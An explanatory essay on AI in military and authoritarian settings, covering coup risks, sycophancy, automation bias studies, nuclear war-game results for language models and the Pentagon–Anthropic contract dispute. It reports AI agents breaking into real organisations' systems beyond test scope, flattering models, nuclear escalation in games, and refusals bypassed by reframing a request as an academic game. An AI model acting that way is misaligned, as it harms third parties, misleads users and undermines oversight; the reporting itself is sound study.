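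A state can sometimes keep foreign weapons working after the supplier cuts it off. The Shah of Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States, which stopped supplying parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran kept some of them flying for decades by taking parts from others, smuggling parts and making its own. Software that finds targets is harder to maintain without the supplier because, as the Avengers team found, it goes out of date when the enemy changes. A supplier could therefore weaken a customer's army just by withholding updates.

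A ruler could guard against engineers as he does against dangerous generals, by putting a relative in charge of updates, splitting the work among rival teams or buying from several suppliers. Davidson and colleagues recommend several suppliers to democracies, so that no single company can turn the whole force against the government. These measures have much the same drawbacks as coup-proofing. Drones from rival suppliers may not share data well, and a relative who runs the update server may miss a flaw that a better engineer would catch. The ruler would face the loyalty-competence trade-off again when hiring programmers.

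A leader who replaced officers with machines would have fewer people to watch, since secret police can follow 50 engineers more easily than 5,000 officers. But each engineer may be able to do more damage than a colonel, who commands only his own regiment.

### One fault in every unit

Enemies can also break into a system without anyone's help. Davidson and colleagues warn that machines designed in a hurry by the same AI are likely to share code, and therefore flaws. A hacker who finds one flaw could disable some units and take over others.

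Suppose ten units guard a capital, and each has a 5% chance of turning on the ruler. If the ten human commanders decide independently, the chance that six or more turn is about 3 in a million. If the ten units are machines that share one flaw, and there is a 5% chance that an enemy exploits it, the chance that all ten turn is 5%. Real commanders don't decide independently, since each watches what the others do, so the human figure is much too low. But commanders usually have to talk to one another before they act, which gives the secret police a chance to find out, while a hacker can send a false update to every machine without having to recruit any commanders.

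A machine can also go beyond its orders without serving anyone else. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had gone outside the scope of security tests and broken into the computers of real organisations. The agents were trying to complete tasks their developers had set, and the reports are not evidence of secret loyalty. They show that a system can pursue its task in ways its owner never approved, but because they concern language-model agents on computer networks, they are little help in estimating how often a drone would make a similar error. If a weapon crossed a border to complete its mission and started a war, a ruler might find that almost as dangerous as treason.

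### The ruler as captive

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, Harari argues that a dictator who uses AI as an adviser will have a subordinate he can't control. He says autocrats have always had most to fear from powerful subordinates. No Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. When one person holds all the power, anyone who controls that person controls the state, and Harari thinks AI could easily learn to manipulate a paranoid autocrat.

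Roman history also suggests a defence, which is to keep a second source of information. From AD 26 the emperor Tiberius lived on Capri, while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of the mail that reached him. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia got a letter past Sejanus and warned the emperor of a plot. Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31. A modern ruler's second source could be an AI system from another supplier or inspectors who still visit the barracks.

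Harari's analogy is weak in one respect, because Sejanus wanted power and nobody has shown that today's AI systems do. But a ruler could become dependent even on a system that has no desires. If its makers have trained it to please him, its reports may drift towards what he likes to hear, and he may already have dismissed the people who would have corrected them. Harari has said elsewhere that an algorithmic takeover is easier in an authoritarian regime, and that the missing condition is enough trust in the algorithm among those at the top.

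The word "loyalty" may mislead a ruler who applies it to a machine. The American philosopher Josiah Royce, in *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), defined it as a person's willing devotion to a cause. By that definition a machine can't be loyal, however reliably it obeys. A devoted guard may fight on for a ruler who has lost his palace and his radio, but a machine guard obeys anyone its software accepts as authorized. A usurper who steals the command codes can therefore take over the guard without winning over any soldiers, which makes the codes a more tempting target than a barracks.

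### When a ruler would prefer the machine

A simple calculation with invented numbers compares these dangers with a machine's fighting ability. Suppose the ruler's payoff is the chance that nobody betrays him multiplied by the chance of military success. A machine's chance of failing the ruler, *f*, covers hacking, secret loyalty, sabotage by engineers and anything else that turns it against him or disables it.

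| | Strong foreign threat | Weak foreign threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Able officer** | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| **Loyal officer** | 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 |
| **Machine** | (1 − *f*) × 0.75 | (1 − *f*) × 0.96 |
| **Ruler prefers the machine if *f* is below** | about 25% | about 11% |

Without machines, the ruler picks the able officer when the foreign threat is strong and the loyal one when it is weak. The machine has to beat whichever officer he would have picked. Under the strong threat, (1 − *f*) × 0.75 must be greater than 0.56, so *f* must be less than about 25%. Under the weak threat, (1 − *f*) × 0.96 must be greater than 0.855, so *f* must be less than about 11%.

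In this example, a ruler with a dangerous neighbour accepts a less trustworthy machine because his alternative is an able officer who might betray him anyway. A ruler who fears his own officers does the same. If the chance of staying loyal under the weak threat fell to 60% for the able officer and 80% for the loyal one, the ruler's best human choice would be the loyal officer, worth 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. He would then accept a machine with a failure rate of up to 25%.

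The result depends heavily on how well the machine fights. If it won only 60% of the time against the strong enemy, he would choose it only if *f* were below 7%, and if it won less than 56% of the time, he would never choose it. The armies that have struggled most to use AI would therefore have the least reason to trust it with an officer's job.

A ruler would also have trouble estimating *f*. To be 95% confident that it is below 25%, he would need 11 realistic tests without a failure, and to be as confident that it is below 11%, he would need 26. Even then, the tests are informative only if the machine would behave the same way in a real coup. A system secretly loyal to someone else might behave perfectly until that person needed it. The formula also treats every betrayal as equally bad, although a ruler may survive one disloyal general and not survive a guard that turns on him all at once.

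### Using AI to watch the officers

A ruler could keep his officers and use AI to search their messages, travel and bank records for signs of a plot. Rulers already screen officers without AI. South Korean prosecutors allege that officials prepared a blacklist to keep generals who opposed martial law from promotion, partly with material handed over in September 2024, Financial News reports. The former counterintelligence chief, Yeo In-hyung, refused to answer questions about it. If the allegation is true, officials screened the wrong ranks, because the clearest resistance to martial law that December came from colonels and lieutenant colonels. With AI, screening every rank would take little effort.

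Plotters are hard to identify because they are rare. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 officers are plotting, and that software flags 90% of plotters and 2% of everyone else. It flags 9 plotters and about 100 innocent officers, so only one flagged officer in twelve is guilty. If the ruler arrests them all, he loses about a hundred loyal officers and gives the rest a reason to plot. If he investigates them first, he needs people he trusts to do it, and they could protect their friends or frame their rivals.

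Real software might do worse than this. Lindsay expected AI to suit surveillance, but a conspiracy among officers is more like war as he describes it. There are few past examples to learn from, and the plotters know that someone is watching, so they can meet in person and leave their phones at home.

Monitoring would still make able officers more attractive if it worked. Suppose it raised the able officer's chance of staying loyal from 80% to 95% in the example with a strong foreign threat. His value would rise to 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.665, and a machine would have to fail less than about 11% of the time to be worth more. But officers who fear that software will misread a complaint may stop reporting bad news or using their initiative. If that cut the chance of victory from 70% to 60%, the able officer would be worth 0.57, and the ruler would have gained almost nothing from monitoring.

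In the near future, most rulers will probably find it easier to monitor officers than to replace them. Monitoring needs no robots, and rulers can adopt it gradually. Soldiers can still refuse orders, though a colonel who knows that software is recording his delay may be less willing to turn back a helicopter.

### Few signs of the choice so far

There is little direct evidence that rulers are choosing machines because they distrust officers. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that autocrats would do so but gave no cases. Davidson and colleagues use invented scenarios, and Harari uses Roman emperors as examples. The autonomous weapons now in use have simpler explanations. Russia's V2U can work without a radio link, which is reason enough to build it in a war where jamming is widespread. Many of the keenest buyers of military AI, including Ukraine, South Korea and the United States, are not dictatorships.

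We could learn more about whom a ruler fears from where he puts his autonomous weapons than from how many he buys. If he mainly fears a foreign army, he would probably send them to the front and let his generals control them. If he mainly fears the generals, he would probably give the weapons to his palace guard or interior ministry, keep the command codes from the regular army, and accept machines that fight less well than the officers they replace.

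## Whether leaders and officers trust machine advice over human advice

A ruler who keeps his officers can still turn to a machine for advice, because subordinates who fear punishment tend to report good news. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to claim record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958 and later cut the figure to 200 million. By then it had taken grain from the villages based on the larger figure, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him, which showed other officials that they could be punished for speaking candidly.

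### An adviser with no career to protect

Exaggeration grows as a report moves up the ranks. If a captain overstates the number of working vehicles by 10%, and three superiors in turn each add another 10%, the ruler receives a figure that is 46% too high (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). Software has no post to lose for delivering bad news, so it lacks that motive to exaggerate. Using software to collect the numbers straight from the captains would cut the error to 10%, and using it to count vehicles in satellite pictures might avoid the error altogether.

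But a satellite can't show whether the engines start or whether the crews would fire on a crowd. The ruler's software has to rely on people's reports for that, and a captain who knows software will process his report has as much reason to lie as before.

More data doesn't correct an exaggeration that all the reports share. Suppose each report on a unit's readiness is 20 percentage points too high, with a random error of about 10 points on top. Averaging 100 reports cuts the random error to about 1 point (10 ÷ √100), but the average is still 20 points too high, so the ruler would get a wrong answer that looked precise. He could measure the exaggeration by inspecting a few units at random, but he would need inspectors he trusted.

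In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI is especially risky for autocracies. Elections, protests and a free press give democratic leaders a rough idea of when a policy is failing. An autocracy suppresses those signals, so software trained on the remaining data will tend to confirm what the leadership already believes. Officials who act on its results then produce more data of the same kind.

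Another political scientist, Eddie Yang, has tested part of this argument with data on censorship in China. He found that software for identifying posts to censor became less accurate as censorship and repression increased, because people who fear punishment hide what they think. The loss of accuracy was larger in crises, when people spoke more openly, and extra data didn't easily make up for it. Yang's results suggest that an authoritarian government's control over data makes the data worse, whereas Jon Lindsay had expected that control to make AI well suited to censorship. Yang studied social media rather than military reports, but officers who fear punishment have similar reasons to hide the truth.

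### Machines that agree with their users

Language models can also err through sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it had made the model's answers too flattering. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users.

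For *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three models questions in mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right. A better measure of the danger is how often they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which happened in about 15% of all cases.

Myra Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right, rated the answers as better, and trusted the model more.

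A ruler who reacted the same way would prefer a flattering machine to an honest one. The machine's supplier wants to keep its contract, so it has much the same reason to please him as a courtier does. Newer models may flatter less than the ones in these studies. A careful ruler could also hide that he favours an attack when he asks what might make it fail, or have someone else ask.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

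Even sound machine advice helps only if people give it the right weight. They may accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias, or reject a machine's advice even when it is better than a human's, which is called algorithm aversion.

Trusting machines too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, faults in the automatic tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three friendly airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that the crews usually relied on the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified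 the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

To find out when people make each mistake, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training.

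Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. A thoroughly trained human analyst was the most persuasive adviser. When the adviser was still in training, people were more likely to change their answer for an algorithm than for a human. The public therefore had no fixed preference for machines or people, and seems to have trusted experienced humans most and inexperienced humans least.

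How often people changed their answers on an algorithm's advice also varied with their knowledge of AI. After adjusting for other differences, the rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to listen to anyone who might know more. The low rate of changing answers among people who knew most about AI could reflect better judgment or stubbornness.

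### How West Point cadets compared

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure mistakes, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's advice.

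| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easy rounds with an algorithm | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the advice was correct, as a share of all easy rounds with an algorithm | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

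The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The rates for algorithms and humans were almost the same, at 6.5% and 6.1%. In a separate set of questions, the cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less likely to think AI was more accurate than people.

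The researchers suggest that West Point's training helps, though they say they can't prove it. The two groups differ in other ways. The public sample came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Only 45% of invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested or diligent. West Point also selects its students, so they might have done just as well before they arrived.

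Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. The cadets' figures make this doubtful. Their percentages cover 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 expected if every easy round with an algorithm as adviser counted (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 versions of the experiment). The advice should have been right in about half of the 516, or 258. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of good advice, which would mean that the cadets turned down nearly 90% of it. More probably, the count includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

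Better evidence of algorithm aversion comes from Israel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) presents a study in which researchers built a close copy of a real AI targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants tended to reject the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, they were less averse to it and considered its advice more thoughtfully.

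These participants and their task were much closer to real targeting than cadets sorting aircraft. But some of what the study counts as aversion may be sound judgment. An officer can accept that the software has identified a building correctly and still decide that destroying it would kill too many civilians.

Requiring human approval doesn't by itself strike the right balance between the two mistakes. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on American aircraft carriers. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer flies that part better and a pilot who corrects it is more likely to crash. Pilots can rely on the computer because the Navy has tested it on the same manoeuvre many times, but no army can repeatedly test advice about whether to start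 a war.

### Approving a system without trusting it

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied officers who are closer to high command than cadets are. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which presents invented systems and varies their features at random to estimate how much each feature affects trust. In *Trust but verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, he says he varied nine features, including how the military used the systems, with what results and under what oversight.

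*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members were sceptical about working with AI in an imagined war against an enemy nearly as strong as the United States. Their trust depended on a system's technical features, how effective they thought it was, and how closely regulators oversaw it. Similarly, the cadets were more willing to follow a well-tested adviser.

Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve of AI weapons they don't trust, which he considers a serious problem. This could happen because an officer expects the enemy to field the same technology, or assumes that someone else will check the output. Officers may also judge a system against the alternative. For example, a system that is wrong a third of the time may still seem better than an exhausted staff that is wrong half the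 time.

The public shows a similar pattern. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. For each one-point increase in perceived risk on a seven-point scale, support was 0.10 points higher. The researchers suggest that some people fear AI because it is powerful and therefore want their own side to have it, though one survey isn't enough to confirm this.

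Belief in AI's benefits predicted support much more strongly, at 0.45 points, followed by a hawkish outlook at 0.17. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no relation to overall support for military AI, but it did predict opposition to fully autonomous lethal force. Even so, Britain was the only country where the average score for that use fell below 4, the middle of the scale. The survey measured which uses people found appropriate, so it doesn't show whether they would follow a machine's advice themselves.

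A ruler could adopt a machine he doesn't trust if he trusts his generals even less. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that a nuclear-armed regime that feared a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

### Language models in war games

Whether a leader should trust a machine's advice depends partly on how it differs from human advice. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a war game between the United States and China, and found that they agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion among the players or only to state a team's decision. The models also failed to reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and preferences.

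More recent models are not always more aggressive than people. In the crises simulated for *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both humans and models chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first. Gemini and Claude escalated most sharply, ChatGPT stayed fairly stable, and the human participants fell in between.

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports the most alarming results. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting games against itself twice.

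| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

The game was designed to create accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a harsher one. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

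Fourteen plays are too few to rank the models. Nine out of 14 is consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 87%, a range that includes the results of the other two models. Each game also had a winner and a loser, and a deadline made defeat final, which gave the models a reason to gamble that a real leader might not have. Payne had no human players in the same game to compare with the models.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarming results. It tested eight models on expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers. The share of answers recommending either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM,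 both Chinese models.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. One reason is that a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using one on each turn, it would do so in about 28% of games:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 0.28

That is still far below the 64% to 86% that Payne found. The rest of the difference probably comes from the pressure of a continuing contest, the deadlines, and the larger number of nuclear options.

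The models' advice in the benchmark also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that the difference may make strategic sense, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The difference could also mean that the leader with the fewest people able to contradict him would get the most aggressive advice.

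Wording and language also affect the models' behavior. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested the newest models in this research, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight models escalated more often when the researchers primed them with coercion. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 6.6% to 13.5% of rounds, while Claude Opus 4.7's rose only from 6.1% to 7.7%.

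*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear decision and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine made the choice when it was presented as a move in an academic game. A leader's staff could reframe the question just as easily to get around a refusal.

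Models may also change their advice when nothing in the question has changed. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore keep asking. If a model recommended one 20% of the time, five independent attempts would produce at least one such recommendation with a probability of 67%:

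1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Human advisers disagree too, and the benchmark has no human answers to show whether they would be more consistent. But a general who changed his mind about nuclear weapons five times in an afternoon would lose his credibility, whereas a model's inconsistency can go unnoticed because an aide can show the leader only one of its five answers.

### Sitting leaders and the officers of autocracies

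None of these studies tested a sitting leader, military officers in an autocracy, or a decision with real consequences, such as deaths or the end of a career. The American cadets, the war-college officers and the Israeli personnel all serve democracies. Both nine-country surveys included people in China, and the earlier one included Russians, but they were members of the public.

Fear could make an autocracy's officers more prone to automation bias. If the ruler has endorsed a system, an officer who follows its advice has an excuse if the attack goes wrong, but one who overrides it must answer for the result alone. An officer may then approve a target he privately thinks is a mistake. Better training in how AI works may have helped the cadets, but it would do little for him because he already thinks the advice is bad.

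Leaders can also reject good advice whatever its source. In June 1941 Soviet intelligence repeatedly warned Stalin that Germany was about to invade. Days before the attack, he wrote an obscene dismissal on a report from an agent in the German air ministry. He suspected the warnings were disinformation meant to draw him into a war. Software that counted German divisions in photographs would have had no motive to deceive him, but he could still have believed that the Germans had staged the scenes.

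## How defence contracts shape what AI companies build

Leaders who want machines that fight or advise usually have to buy them from private companies, most of which earn far more from civilian customers. A government can change what those companies build by paying for special versions, setting the terms of use, deciding who may work on classified networks, and excluding firms that refuse. The Pentagon has used all of these methods with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and their dispute is unusually well documented in public.

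### A separate model for secret work

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI got agreements with the same ceiling that summer. The money was for adapting commercial models to military work, so it rewarded firms that made special versions. Anthropic already had one, Claude Gov, which the Pentagon had used since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

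Officials need special versions partly because the ordinary ones refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

Access to classified networks required larger changes, and Anthropic gave up most of its means of noticing misuse. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. Anthropic runs software on its commercial model that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Similar software on Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. The company also can't see what officials ask, and it can't alter a model or switch it off after handing it over.

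Anthropic could train the model to behave in certain ways and write limits into the contract. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company had no technical way to enforce either limit.

### What "any lawful use" means

In a January 2026 memo setting out his strategy for an "AI-first" force, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He headed that part "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He also asked for new models within 30 days of public release, so a supplier has to prepare its military version almost as soon as its commercial one. A Pentagon official later said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini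 within four days, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

Under the clause, the law is the only limit on how the military may use a model. A supplier that accepts it agrees in advance to any use that later becomes lawful, and the government can change some of the rules, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, by itself. Surveillance law also has gaps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

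The Pentagon has requested more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare in 2027, compared with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, though the two categories may not cover the same things. In September 2026 it announced a command for autonomous warfare, which should give companies that build software for it a lasting customer.

### How the talks failed

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Pentagon officials told the Times that Anthropic had presented 25 pages of them. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

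In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI systems were not reliable enough to run them, though he wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, so his limit would probably have allowed a drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot has picked. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance more on principle, because he thought it incompatible with democracy even where it was legal.

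Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was more concerned with who would decide on exceptions to Anthropic's limits. In a court declaration, he said the company's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of those limits. Commanders would not want to plan an operation that depended on such a call. Michael told Pirate Wires that a missile shield in orbit might have 90 seconds to hit its target, too little time for a person to find the missile and fire. Although Michael said Anthropic had been amenable on that point, the company could still refuse later exceptions.

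Hegseth compared Anthropic to Raytheon, which doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles. The comparison works well for political decisions, such as which country to attack, but less well for reliability. The military can test a missile against a fairly narrow specification, while a language model may fail in ways its maker understands better than the customer does. Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from knowing how the models behaved and where they failed.

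On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for defence. Amodei replied publicly on the 26th that he could not "in good conscience" agree. He noted that the threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

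At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

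### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and argued only that it couldn't trust the company. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

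The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the needs of the war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

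The majority held that this second law does not require malice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates. The majority also found that Hegseth acted because the contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. The law firm criticises the ruling and asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would now count as a risk too.

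The Pentagon has a good case for buying elsewhere. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. The claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with is much weaker, because the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company and used its models in the war.

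### The Air Force letter and the NSA

The Times article reports that in mid-July 2026 the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their business with the Pentagon. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and said they didn't have to remove anything for now, but warned that the guidance could change again depending on the court cases. A Pentagon official called the reversal temporary and the department's own ban absolute.

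The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications, never fully stopped using Anthropic's models. It used Mythos, which had done so well in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One former official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to guide the work and customise models.

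Elsewhere the Pentagon replaced Claude. Officials said in August that nearly all the military systems that had used it now ran other models, and that the Maven targeting system had dropped it completely. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson as saying the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael made a narrower claim in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do. Neither statement makes clear whether the NSA still uses Mythos.

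Michael also said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two limits in the court record. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

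### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. Google and xAI also made deals, though the public knows their terms mainly from press reports.

| | "Any lawful use" | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Refused | Prohibits both, by contract only |
| **OpenAI** | Accepted | Limits tied largely to existing law and policy, plus its own safety software |
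| **Google** | Reportedly accepted | Reportedly states that neither is an intended use without proper human oversight, but gives Google no veto |
| **xAI** | Reportedly accepted | None reported |

OpenAI's published wording bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, that limit would shrink. After criticism, the company added a sentence against intentional surveillance of Americans.

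OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep cleared staff involved. Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his employees. After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). If OpenAI's software works, it might stop some misuse that Anthropic could only forbid. But much depends on whether OpenAI may block requests the government considers lawful. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

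OpenAI and Google loosened their policies on military work well before Hegseth threatened Anthropic, so the threat of exclusion doesn't explain all of this. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven. Both changes came as defence work was becoming more attractive and rivals were competing for it.

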